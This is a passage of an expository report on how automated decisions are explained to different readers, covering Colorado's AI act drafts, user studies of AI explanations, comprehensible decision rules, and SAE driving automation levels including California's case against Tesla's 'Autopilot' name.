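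The October draft also presumes that a system influenced a decision if a human reviewed the system's output and the decision matched that output. Crenshaw objects that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but without the presumption a company could claim that a human had independently made almost any automated decision. The draft lets companies rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified at the October hearing.

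### Counting letters

Colorado's attorney general enforces the act, and people can't sue under it. The attorney general will therefore need to find patterns across many decisions, the task for which free text is least suited. Organisations must keep the records needed to show compliance, and keep them for at least three years, but the act's disclosure provisions don't require them to code their reasons or send copies to the state.

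Language models can now sort thousands of letters cheaply, though they misclassify some. The mistakes are tolerable if they affect all organisations equally, but they may affect some more than others.

Suppose two landlords each turn down 1,000 applicants, 100 of them for lack of rental history. The first gives the reason as "lack of rental history", and the software recognises it in 95 of the 100 letters. The second writes that it "could not establish a tenancy record consistent with our criteria", and the software recognises only 60. If the software makes no other mistakes, lack of rental history will appear to account for 9.5% of the first landlord's refusals and 6% of the second's, when the true figure for both is 10%. A landlord with something to hide would also have a reason to write vaguely. If both landlords used a fixed list of reasons and applied it in the same way, they would tick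 the same box.

Boilerplate would reduce this problem, but it would also remove the detail that justified free text. The August draft already shows how it might develop. All seven of its sample texts begin with "An automated system was" and introduce the grounds with a phrase about the "principal reason" or "reasons" for the decision. Three describe the system as the sole basis, and four mention a human contribution. The draft warns companies not to base decisions about their disclosures on the samples, but a company that sends thousands of letters a month will still be tempted to copy the approved wording and fill in the blanks.

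A template like that is close to a coded form, with one field for the system's role, one for the outcome and one for the reasons. The first two would be easy to count. To check the third, an auditor could see how many of the reasons in one company's letters would be equally true of most other people it refused. If nearly all the letters give "credit score and payment history", the company has in effect written its own code list, which, unlike the list in Form C-1, is unpublished.

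## Experiments on how different readers understand explanations

An auditor can check whether a company's letters are specific, but it takes an experiment to find out whether anybody understands them. Most designers of explanation methods never run one. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 7% of papers proposing methods for counterfactual explanations included any evaluation by users.

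Existing experiments measure different things. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) sorted the measures used in 100 user studies into six dimensions. For someone who has been refused a loan, the most important difference is whether researchers ask readers how well they understood an explanation or test them with a task, such as predicting the model's output or naming a change that would alter it.

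### How many concepts people can handle

Researchers can fairly easily vary the size of a vocabulary with image-recognition models. A concept-based explanation explains a model's label using a fixed list of things people can name, such as "bed" or "sky". Each concept has a weight, and the weights of the concepts in a picture add up to a score for the label. In one explanation of the label "bedroom", a bed adds 4.2 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. A picture containing a bed and a sofa therefore scores 2.9, but someone who overlooks the bed will calculate −1.3 and probably choose another label.

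*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested concept-based explanations on people. Some explanation methods at the time used more than 1,000 concepts. The team recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant looked at ten pictures and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. Software turned the marks into scores for four possible labels, and the participant guessed which label the model had chosen. A comparison group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

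| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Model's label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the label that scored highest based on the participant's marks matched the model's label. Random guessing would match it 25% of the time. The team used only pictures for which correct marks led to the model's label, so a participant who made no mistakes would have reached 100%. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore made more than a third of the predictions wrong.

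Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit at 32 concepts, based on the fall in recognition and on what people said they wanted. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts after seeing how many of the model's outputs each explained correctly. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. But accuracy in predicting the label hardly changed with the number of concepts, and nobody did the task with more than 32, so the limit reflects the largest number tested rather than a sudden collapse in understanding.

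Later designers have drawn stronger conclusions from these figures than the data support. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats eight concepts as the best number for human accuracy and counts how many of its explanations use eight or fewer. But people with 8 concepts scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than those with 16, while individual scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. With roughly 30 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on people since.

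A longer list of concepts does not always make an explanation more faithful. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), four methods barely improved, or got worse on at least one measure, as they added concepts. Two others improved steadily and then levelled off. With the first four, designers may lose very little faithfulness by shortening the list.

Participants in the 2022 experiment went through a whole list of terms to decide which applied, as hospital coders did when they tried ICD-11, and both groups often left something out. An applicant who receives an American credit notice reads only the few reasons that the lender ticked. A limit on how many concepts people can check is therefore more useful for designing the lender's form than for designing the applicant's letter.

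There is less evidence on how long the letter should be. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) includes a study of explanations for automated scheduling decisions, in which 64.1% of one group found the shorter of two explanations easier to understand. This figure measures how easy people found the explanations, not what they learned from them.

Even a short list will fail if its readers understand the terms differently. *ConEx* (2026) describes a way to check for this, in which 58 participants described a highlighted part of a picture in one or two words and software compared their descriptions. A concept is good if different people describe it similarly and describe other concepts differently. A lender could do much the same by asking applicants to put "unacceptable type of credit references" into their own words.

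### Ratings and results

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what people said about explanations with how well they could predict an AI's decisions. They showed 200 participants graphs and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. Highlighting marked the part of the graph on which the AI had based its choice. The graphs represented nothing in the real world, so participants could not rely on common sense. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

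One group saw highlighting in exactly the right place. For the other groups, the highlighting overlapped with the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it does not show that small errors are harmless. Slightly misplaced highlighting still points to roughly the right part of a graph, whereas a credit notice that leaves out a reason gives no hint of the missing reason.

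Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted the AI's answers much better than chance. Some of these participants described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. A person can evidently learn to predict a system's answers without being able to explain them, so a regulator who needs a written account of a model should test separately whether people can explain it.

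The participants' own ratings matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Baer and colleagues had not planned this as a main test, so someone should repeat it. If the result holds, a bank cannot use a satisfaction survey to check whether its notices mislead people, because people's ratings would not match their accuracy when the notices contain errors.

Researchers still use ratings as evidence of understanding. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), for example, suggests that concepts improve people's understanding of causes, because participants agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them understand these. The differences between groups were small even on that measure.

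Röber and colleagues used tasks instead, with 236 participants and an AI that estimated house prices. One group received no explanations, another received feature attributions, and the other two received counterfactual explanations, one with exact values and the other with ranges. To take an invented example, an exact explanation might be that the estimate would have passed $400,000 if the floor area had been 120 square metres, while one with ranges would give 115 to 140 square metres.

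Participants first saw the AI's estimate and its explanation, then estimated the true price themselves. Only those given ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. The researchers then hid the AI's estimates and asked participants to predict them, but none of the explanations made a significant difference.

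Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as better understanding of the model, but participants may simply have relied more on the AI. When participants could see all the details of a house, those given ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so staying closer to the AI's estimate would have improved their results even if they didn't know how it worked. Such reliance helps only when the AI is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that rules and examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions even when these were wrong.

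### Reasons mistaken for advice

Someone who has been refused credit needs to know what she can conclude from the explanation she is given, but she rarely needs to predict a model's output. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people can conclude from explanations, using a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They began with long interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning.

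The interviewers showed three kinds of explanation for one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and curves that plot how the score would change if one factor rose or fell and the others stayed the same. Each kind can be used to answer some questions but not others.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors mattered most? | Yes | No | No |
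| Did this factor's current value help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would reach the target score? | No | Yes | Yes |

People generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it did not, they seldom noticed, and they worked out an answer from their own assumptions. Four of the nine people thought a factor's negative contribution showed which way to change it. Seven thought the factors in a counterfactual explanation must be the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves.

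These reasonable-sounding guesses can be wrong. Suppose a model prefers applicants with two or three loans and marks down everyone else. "Number of loans" then counts against both a person with one loan and a person with six, but the first would need more loans to score better and the second would need fewer. American credit notices are open to the same misreading. The kind of counterfactual explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case carries a different risk. A customer who learns that six more months at her address would have been enough may conclude that her address was the main problem.

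Showing the nine people all three explanations together did not reliably correct their mistakes. They tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question, and when another explanation seemed to agree with it, they became more confident in the mistake.

In an online experiment with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes. One group saw only an explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question and why. For a third group, the chatbot then supplied another explanation that could. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

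| Share of all answers that were correct | Attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot explained the limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot explained the limits and added an explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Participants who had only an attribution got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but, judging by their total score, recognised only about 37% of the unanswerable ones. Participants with the full chatbot recognised about 73%. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

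Some of the gain may come from practice, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, against 10 for the others, and had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. The results still suggest adding an inexpensive sentence to refusal letters, such as "These factors counted most, but this list does not show what you would need to change." It would probably help less than the chatbot, which answered each person's own questions. Even the chatbot achieved less than half of the improvement when it explained only the limits.

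### Readers with and without technical training

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed the same explanations to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons for its moves, one only announced them, and the third displayed the numbers its software used to choose them, without labels.

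The AI students and the people without AI knowledge both ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall, but they disagreed about the other two. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher ranking, and they also considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves. People without AI knowledge viewed the announcements more favourably.

Neither group could have decoded the numbers, because nothing on the screen showed which number belonged to which move. The students had recently studied the technique behind such numbers, which may have made them confident without helping them understand. The popular reasons may not reflect how the robots actually chose their moves, because the program that generated them was designed to make them plausible and human-sounding. Participants ranked the robots on qualities such as understandability, but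 the study did not test whether participants had understood them.

Training seems to help with harder material. In a small evaluation of a visual tool described in *XALIGN* (2026), people who already knew explanation methods could connect the model's rules with its feature attributions more easily than the only meteorology expert could. But all of them found it hard to work out why the model had made a particular prediction, because the factors interacted.

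#### Lawyers

A regulator's staff may know the law well but have no background in machine learning. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts on EU data protection to imagine advising a bank whose model had refused a customer credit. The experts judged several explanations the bank might give. Nine completed a questionnaire, and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

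All nine saw a chart of the factors that mattered most across all customers. They found it unhelpful, mainly because it contained nothing about the customer in question. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision:

- a plot of Shapley contributions, the measure that lenders can use to rank reasons for refusal
- examples of similar customers whom the model would have accepted
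- a pair of rules, one giving the grounds for the refusal and the other the conditions for acceptance.

The experts preferred these to the general chart but disagreed about how clear they were. One called the plot "too difficult for me", and several wanted plain text. One expert found the rules clearer than the alternatives, but another thought they were too hard for an ordinary customer.

The experts also judged each explanation by what the customer could do with it. One thought that the examples of accepted customers would please an applicant, who could see how to improve her chances, but would not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. American credit notices have these two purposes, and an explanation can evidently serve one without the other. Another expert pointed out that customers can contest a decision without understanding the explanation, as long as it shows them where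 to ask for more information.

The model had classified the customer as high-risk correctly in half of the questions and wrongly in the other half. The experts gave much the same answers in both cases. This could mean that they cared about how the model worked whatever the outcome, as one of them explained, but the study did not test whether they could detect a wrongful refusal from the explanation.

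State and colleagues selected the experts for their knowledge and do not claim that their views are typical. The experts also rated their own understanding and guessed an average customer's. Lawyers may be good at judging whether a letter meets a legal standard, but there is no reason to assume they know how a customer will understand it.

#### Finance professionals and developers

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, from executives to developers, between April and November 2025. The participants ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance, and explained their rankings. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for even considering a system. Ease of understanding then affected whether colleagues adopted it.

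One participant recalled showing plots of Shapley contributions to a business team that was used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models. The team did not understand the plots, so the participant built a "translation layer" that sorted the factors by whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex.

This is a small shared vocabulary, and "complex" looks very much like its catch-all category. It would hold the factors whose effect changes direction or depends on other factors, which are the ones colleagues are most likely to misunderstand. Others in the study used language models to put the contributions into words. Evite and colleagues asked professionals about their work but did not test their comprehension or interview any bank customers.

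Developers find it hard to write for people outside their field. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers wrote explanations of a medical AI system for its end users, under a policy that required clear and accessible language. None of the explanations fully complied. Many read like internal documentation, with terms such as "confusion matrix", a table of a model's correct and incorrect predictions. A fixed list of approved phrases would at least keep this jargon out of explanations, if someone had tested the phrases on ordinary readers.

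*Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) shows how such a test could work, though it covers website terms of service rather than AI decisions. Participants rated how understandable they found standard statements summarising the terms. The ratings were fairly high overall, but low or inconsistent for some statements. Participants and experts also disagreed about which side some terms favoured and how strongly. A designer could use such results to decide which phrases to rewrite and which need an explanation beside them.

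No experiment appears to have given citizens, regulators and engineers the same explanations and tested what each group could do with them. The existing studies are hard to combine because each used different material. If lawyers struggle with a plot and lay people do well with a list of factors, the difference could come from the readers, the format or the questions.

### Invented applicants and short tests

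None of the participants in these experiments had been refused a loan, and the worst outcome of a misunderstanding was a wrong answer in a paid study. A real applicant might read the letter more carefully, or might be too upset or rushed to do so. It is hard to say which way this difference biases the results.

She would also know things that no participant could know about an invented applicant, such as her true income and whether she ever missed a payment. That knowledge lets her spot an error in the bank's record. The right to dispute a credit report depends on this ability, which remains largely untested because none of the task-based experiments asked people to find a wrong entry in their own file.

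Online samples probably make explanations look clearer than they are. Xuan and colleagues accepted only people with a desktop computer and an approval rating of at least 95% for earlier work on the recruitment site. Ehsan and colleagues' participants were 25 or younger. People like these are used to following written instructions on a screen. A sample with more people who read with difficulty, or who get the letter in a second language, would be a harder test of the wording.

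For professionals, the short tasks may instead underestimate how well they can learn to use the codes. Röber and colleagues' participants finished within half an hour, while a bank's engineer or a regulator's analyst might use the same codes for years. The Calgary coders became much faster and more consistent at ICD-11 coding with practice, and a test in the first half hour would have missed most of that improvement. A half-hour test also cannot measure what a citizen, who may see only one refusal letter in several years, will remember when she applies again.

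Researchers can reduce the cost of testing by using language models as stand-ins for readers. *ConSim* (2025) does this to compare concept-based explanations on a much larger scale, and presents it as preparation for studies with people, not a substitute. A model could help researchers discard bad phrases early, but it cannot show whether a worried applicant will read the whole letter.

### A decision rule that fits in one sentence

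All these experiments take the decision as given and vary its description. A firm could instead simplify the decision until a complete description is short. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) calculates what this would cost a shop choosing which customers get a discount.

Zhang requires the rule to be a single sentence made of a few conditions joined by "and" or "or". For example, a rule might send an offer to customers who have bought nothing for thirty days and live in Chicago. The sentence has to be the entire rule, with no hidden weights or exceptions, so it can't misrepresent how decisions are made, as a summary of a complicated model can.

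To find the most profitable sentence, a computer turns customer records into many yes-or-no conditions and tries out combinations. With 100 conditions there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, before counting the ways to join them. Checking every combination soon becomes slow, so Zhang also uses a faster method that builds up the sentence step by step. The cost of explanation is then

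ΔΠ = Π_BB − Π_Comp

where Π_BB is the expected profit from the best unrestricted model, or "black box", and Π_Comp is the expected profit from the best sentence.

The data come from a 2003 experiment covering 176,961 households, in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to a random selection of them. Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate what each rule would have earned. The best sentence with three conditions earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best black box. It earned 38 cents more than sending the discount to everybody, which is about 62% of the black box's 61-cent advantage over the same baseline.

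Zhang also shows that searching directly for the best sentence is more profitable than training a black box and then looking for a sentence that imitates it. A firm that wants a rule it can state in full should therefore search for one from the start.

But the winning sentence isn't easy to read. In simplified form, it selects customers who spent a lot at Christmas and did not spend a lot in spring or who spent little during last year's holiday promotion. If the first two conditions belong together, a customer who spent little on every occasion gets the discount because she meets the last one. If every customer must have spent a lot at Christmas, she does not. Zhang intends the first reading, but a customer could easily choose the second. The paper bases its idea of a readable rule on a small number of conditions and earlier research on explanations, and reports no test in which customers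 applied the rule.

Zhang compares the cost of GDPR compliance with the penalties for ignoring the regulation. For a firm with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million a month. If the fine is $20 million and the chance of paying it is 10%, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the firm may decide not to comply. This assumes that compliance requires a rule customers can fully understand. The Court of Justice required less in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which did not make the agency replace its model. Missing a $10 discount is also unlikely to affect anyone seriously enough to trigger the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

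The 7.5% is one retailer's loss on one promotion, and it may be a poor guide to lending. A shop that uses a cruder rule sends some discounts to the wrong people, but a bank that uses one will refuse some applicants who would have repaid and lend to others who won't. Some of the harm falls on customers and doesn't show up in the bank's profits. But every applicant could check the decision herself. If the rule were "refuse anyone with less than 12 months of proven income", the woman who sent two months of invoices would know why the bank refused her and what to send next time.

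## Levels of driving automation: one scale for engineers, regulators and drivers

Engineers, regulators and drivers all use a number from 0 to 5 to describe how much of the driving a car does. The scale comes from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. Unlike a refusal code, which explains a decision after it is made, a driving level describes in advance how a person and a machine will share a task, and a driver who misunderstands it may crash.

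SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021 edition) lists several purposes for its scale: clarifying the driver's role, helping lawmakers define which systems a rule covers, giving engineers a framework for specifications, and saving everyone time. SAE also wanted the scale to work in the media and public debate, so it meant the levels to be a boundary object from the start.

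### The questions that separate the levels

J3016 divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it. Choosing the destination doesn't count as driving. A system's level depends on five questions: whether it steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also watches the road, whether it handles failures by itself, and whether it works wherever a person could drive. Each further "yes" raises the level by one.

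| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person who stands by | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
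| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The conditions in the last column are the system's "operational design domain", for example, slow freeway traffic. A level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it acts only briefly and the driver's role stays the same.

### One commute at Level 2 and Level 3

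Suppose a woman drives to work through city streets and then along a freeway that is jammed most mornings. Her car has a feature that steers and controls the speed in freeway traffic jams. She is the driver on the city streets whether the feature is Level 2 or Level 3, but once she switches it on, her responsibilities depend on its level.

| What happens | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The car creeps forward in the jam | She watches the road | She can read her email |
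| A mattress is lying in the lane | She has to notice it and brake | The car has to detect it and respond |
| Part of the suspension breaks and the car pulls sideways | She corrects it at once | She has to notice and take over, even if the car doesn't ask her to |
| The jam clears and the feature reaches its limits | She takes over when needed, with or without a warning | The car asks her in good time to take over |
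| She leaves the freeway | She drives | She drives |

At Level 3, J3016 calls the person in the driver's seat a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but has to be able to drive again. According to Shi's *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of such systems, gives the user at least ten seconds to take over. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in that time. If the user doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane. A Level 4 feature would bring the car to a safer state without relying on the user, who could therefore sleep.

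Until a mattress appears in the road, someone in the next lane might see no difference between a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car. The level depends on what the designers expect the person in the driver's seat to do, not on what she actually does, so if she falls asleep at Level 2, she is still the driver, though a negligent one.

### How a level gets into law

The manufacturer assigns the level because it depends on the system's design. SAE International points out that testing the car can't answer the questions that separate one level from another. Unlike hospital coders, who can read the same chart and compare their codes, crash investigators who watch the same video can't settle whether a system was Level 2 or Level 3 without the manufacturer's account of what the system was designed to do.

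Regulators have nevertheless built on the scale. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart* reports. In 2021, the department's road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or "automated driving systems", J3016's term for Levels 3 to 5. In December 2021, Germany approved the first Level 3 feature for a series-production car. In Europe, FAME's glossary entry *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (2025) marks the scale as "current consensus".

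J3016 is voluntary. SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", and they don't determine who pays if the woman's car hits the mattress. S&P Global analysts write that most national regulators haven't clarified liability and that some carmakers are therefore unwilling to release products. Many carmakers build cars that a software update could later raise from "L2+" (an unofficial label for advanced Level 2 systems, not a J3016 level) to Level 3. A carmaker may prefer a lower level because it leaves the driver in charge, whereas hospitals could earn more by choosing a more serious code.

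The same analysts report that the Chinese industry has paid much less attention to J3016 since 2020. A worldwide count of crashes by level would be hard to interpret if companies in a market that large describe their systems in other terms.

### What one number leaves out

SAE's examples of Level 4 include a valet feature that parks an empty car after its owner gets out. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to* (Božović, 2026) also describes Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4. A car that can cross a parking lot and one that can carry passengers through a city get the same number because neither needs a person to take over and both work only under certain conditions. The number doesn't show what those conditions are. Level 4 is therefore not always more useful to a buyer than Level 2, because a car whose only automated feature is valet parking still needs her to drive it to the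 parking lot.

The level also doesn't measure how well a system drives. One Level 2 system may follow a curve smoothly while another loses the lane at the top of every hill. A Level 0 car with excellent emergency braking might well be safer than either. The latest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) now states in its scope that it "is not a safety standard".

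Systems at the same level can also have different requirements for the driver. Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are both Level 2. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods and uses a camera to check that they are looking at the road, while ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel essentially all the time. At Levels 4 and 5, the number doesn't show whether staff in a control room are helping the car. To compare crashes fairly, an analyst would need separate fields for operating conditions, driver monitoring and any remote help.

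The 2026 edition also replaces the short names of the levels. "Partial driving automation" becomes driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision necessary. The new wording is better for drivers because it includes what they have to do. But SAE warns that the new descriptions "are NOT the definitions", so engineers and lawyers still have to use the longer technical text.

### What drivers think is safe

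Most buyers see a system's brand name before its level. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, tested five of these names on more than 2,000 drivers. Each participant heard two names, without the car's brand or any description of the system, and judged whether various activities would be safe while using it (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). All five were Level 2 systems, which require the driver to pay attention. Teoh's *Driving Automation Research Program* (2019) gives the share of participants who considered each activity safe, based on about 800 answers for each name.

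| System name | Letting go of the wheel | Phone call | Texting | Watching a video | Nap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 34% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | 21% | 22% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 26% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Driving Assistant Plus | 27% | 27% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 26% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

Because the participants knew only the name, the differences are good evidence that "Autopilot" suggests more freedom than the other names do. Even so, 94% thought a nap would be unsafe with Autopilot. A name can also suggest too little freedom. Super Cruise was the one system of the five that didn't require hands on the wheel, yet only 27% guessed that letting go would be safe.

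IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), a survey of about 600 regular users of one of three Level 2 systems, found a different order. Of the Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise had done no worse than most other names in the first survey, so its name alone is unlikely to explain the 53%. IIHS mentions the hands-free design and commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex. If regulators changed only the names, much of the misunderstanding might therefore remain.

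The official levels may not help drivers much either. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, cite research by Seppelt and colleagues in which laypeople could mainly tell apart the two ends of the scale, and other research in which people sorted the systems into fewer, broader groups than J3016 does. The commuter can manage without knowing the difference between Levels 1 and 2, but she can't safely confuse Levels 2 and 3, which are in the middle of the scale.

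### Three modes for users

Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, blames public confusion largely on the fact that the SAE levels reflect an engineer's view of the car, and proposes categories based on the user's responsibilities. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had taken a similar approach in 2020 with three modes:

| BASt mode | Role of the person in the driver's seat | SAE levels |
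|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Driver, who constantly supervises and corrects the system | 1 and 2 |
| Automated | User, who can do other things but has to respond to a request to take over | 3 |
| Autonomous | Passenger, who has no driving tasks and may sleep | 4 and 5 |

The modes merge Levels 1 and 2, and Levels 4 and 5, but keep the two boundaries at which the person's job changes. BASt's page *User communication* gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example of the assisted mode. A round table at the German transport ministry has adopted the modes. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, and the German motoring association ADAC also use them.

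Shi, who works at BASt, argues that a headline announcing that many drivers treat their cars as self-driving could encourage more drivers to try it, because people tend to copy what they believe others do. Shi uses the IIHS release on the owner survey as an example and recommends telling people what their role is instead. This effect is well established for other behaviour, such as using a phone at the wheel, but Shi reports no test of it on users of driving systems. Withholding such figures would also have a drawback, because regulators need them.

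Czupi and Shi tested displays based on the modes with 37 BASt employees from outside the automotive engineering division. Everyone first read BASt's explanation of the modes, then watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode", and most of their displays included a reminder of the person's role. The other group saw the same icons with names in the style of carmakers' marketing, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

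The first group answered 73% of the questions about their role correctly, against 50% for the second. Six of the 19 people in the first group put all the names in order of automation, while none of the 18 in the second did. But the groups didn't differ significantly on which activities were allowed, with 53% and 44% correct. That question is the closest to what matters on the road, and it resembles the one IIHS asked. Both groups understood the Level 4 system fairly poorly.

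The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the names rather than the reminders. It also doesn't compare the three modes with the six levels, because both groups had read about the modes. The marketing-style names were in English, a foreign language for the participants. But the result suggests that reading a good explanation once isn't enough, since the second group had read it minutes earlier and still got half the questions about their role wrong.

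#### When two vocabularies drift apart

Shi considers the modes fully compatible with J3016 because they only change the point of view. Anyone who knows the level can look up the mode, but someone who knows only that the mode is "assisted" can't tell whether the level is 1 or 2. Some of the words also already have different meanings. BASt uses "automated" only for Level 3, where the person in the driver's seat has to stay available, while J3016 uses it for Levels 3 to 5. A driver who learned the word from BASt and then read an SAE document about automated driving could conclude that she has to stay awake in a robotaxi. J3016 lists "autonomous", BASt's name for its highest mode, as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving".

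Revisions to J3016 can widen the gap between its levels and BASt's modes for drivers. The April 2021 edition was the first to allow for a Level 3 vehicle in which the person standing by to take over is not on board. Anyone riding in that vehicle would be a passenger, but BASt's table says that a Level 3 user has to be ready to drive. BASt wrote its modes for the person in the driver's seat, so the mismatch may never confuse car owners, but it could confuse passengers on a remotely supervised shuttle if the operator used the level to look up their role. Whoever maintains a public vocabulary therefore has to check it against each new edition of the technical one.

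### California's case against "Autopilot"

Tesla introduced the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused the company of misleading advertising. The DMV objected to both names and to the Tesla website's description of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That description fits Level 4 or 5 in J3016, but the cars needed a driver's constant supervision, as Level 2 systems do.

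Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). Tesla also claimed that constitutional free speech protections gave it the right to use them.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla that November. The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension by addressing its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

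The California DMV announced on February 17 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Four days earlier, Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order, according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). Customers have brought separate claims over Tesla's self-driving promises, but in October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californians pursue them as class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

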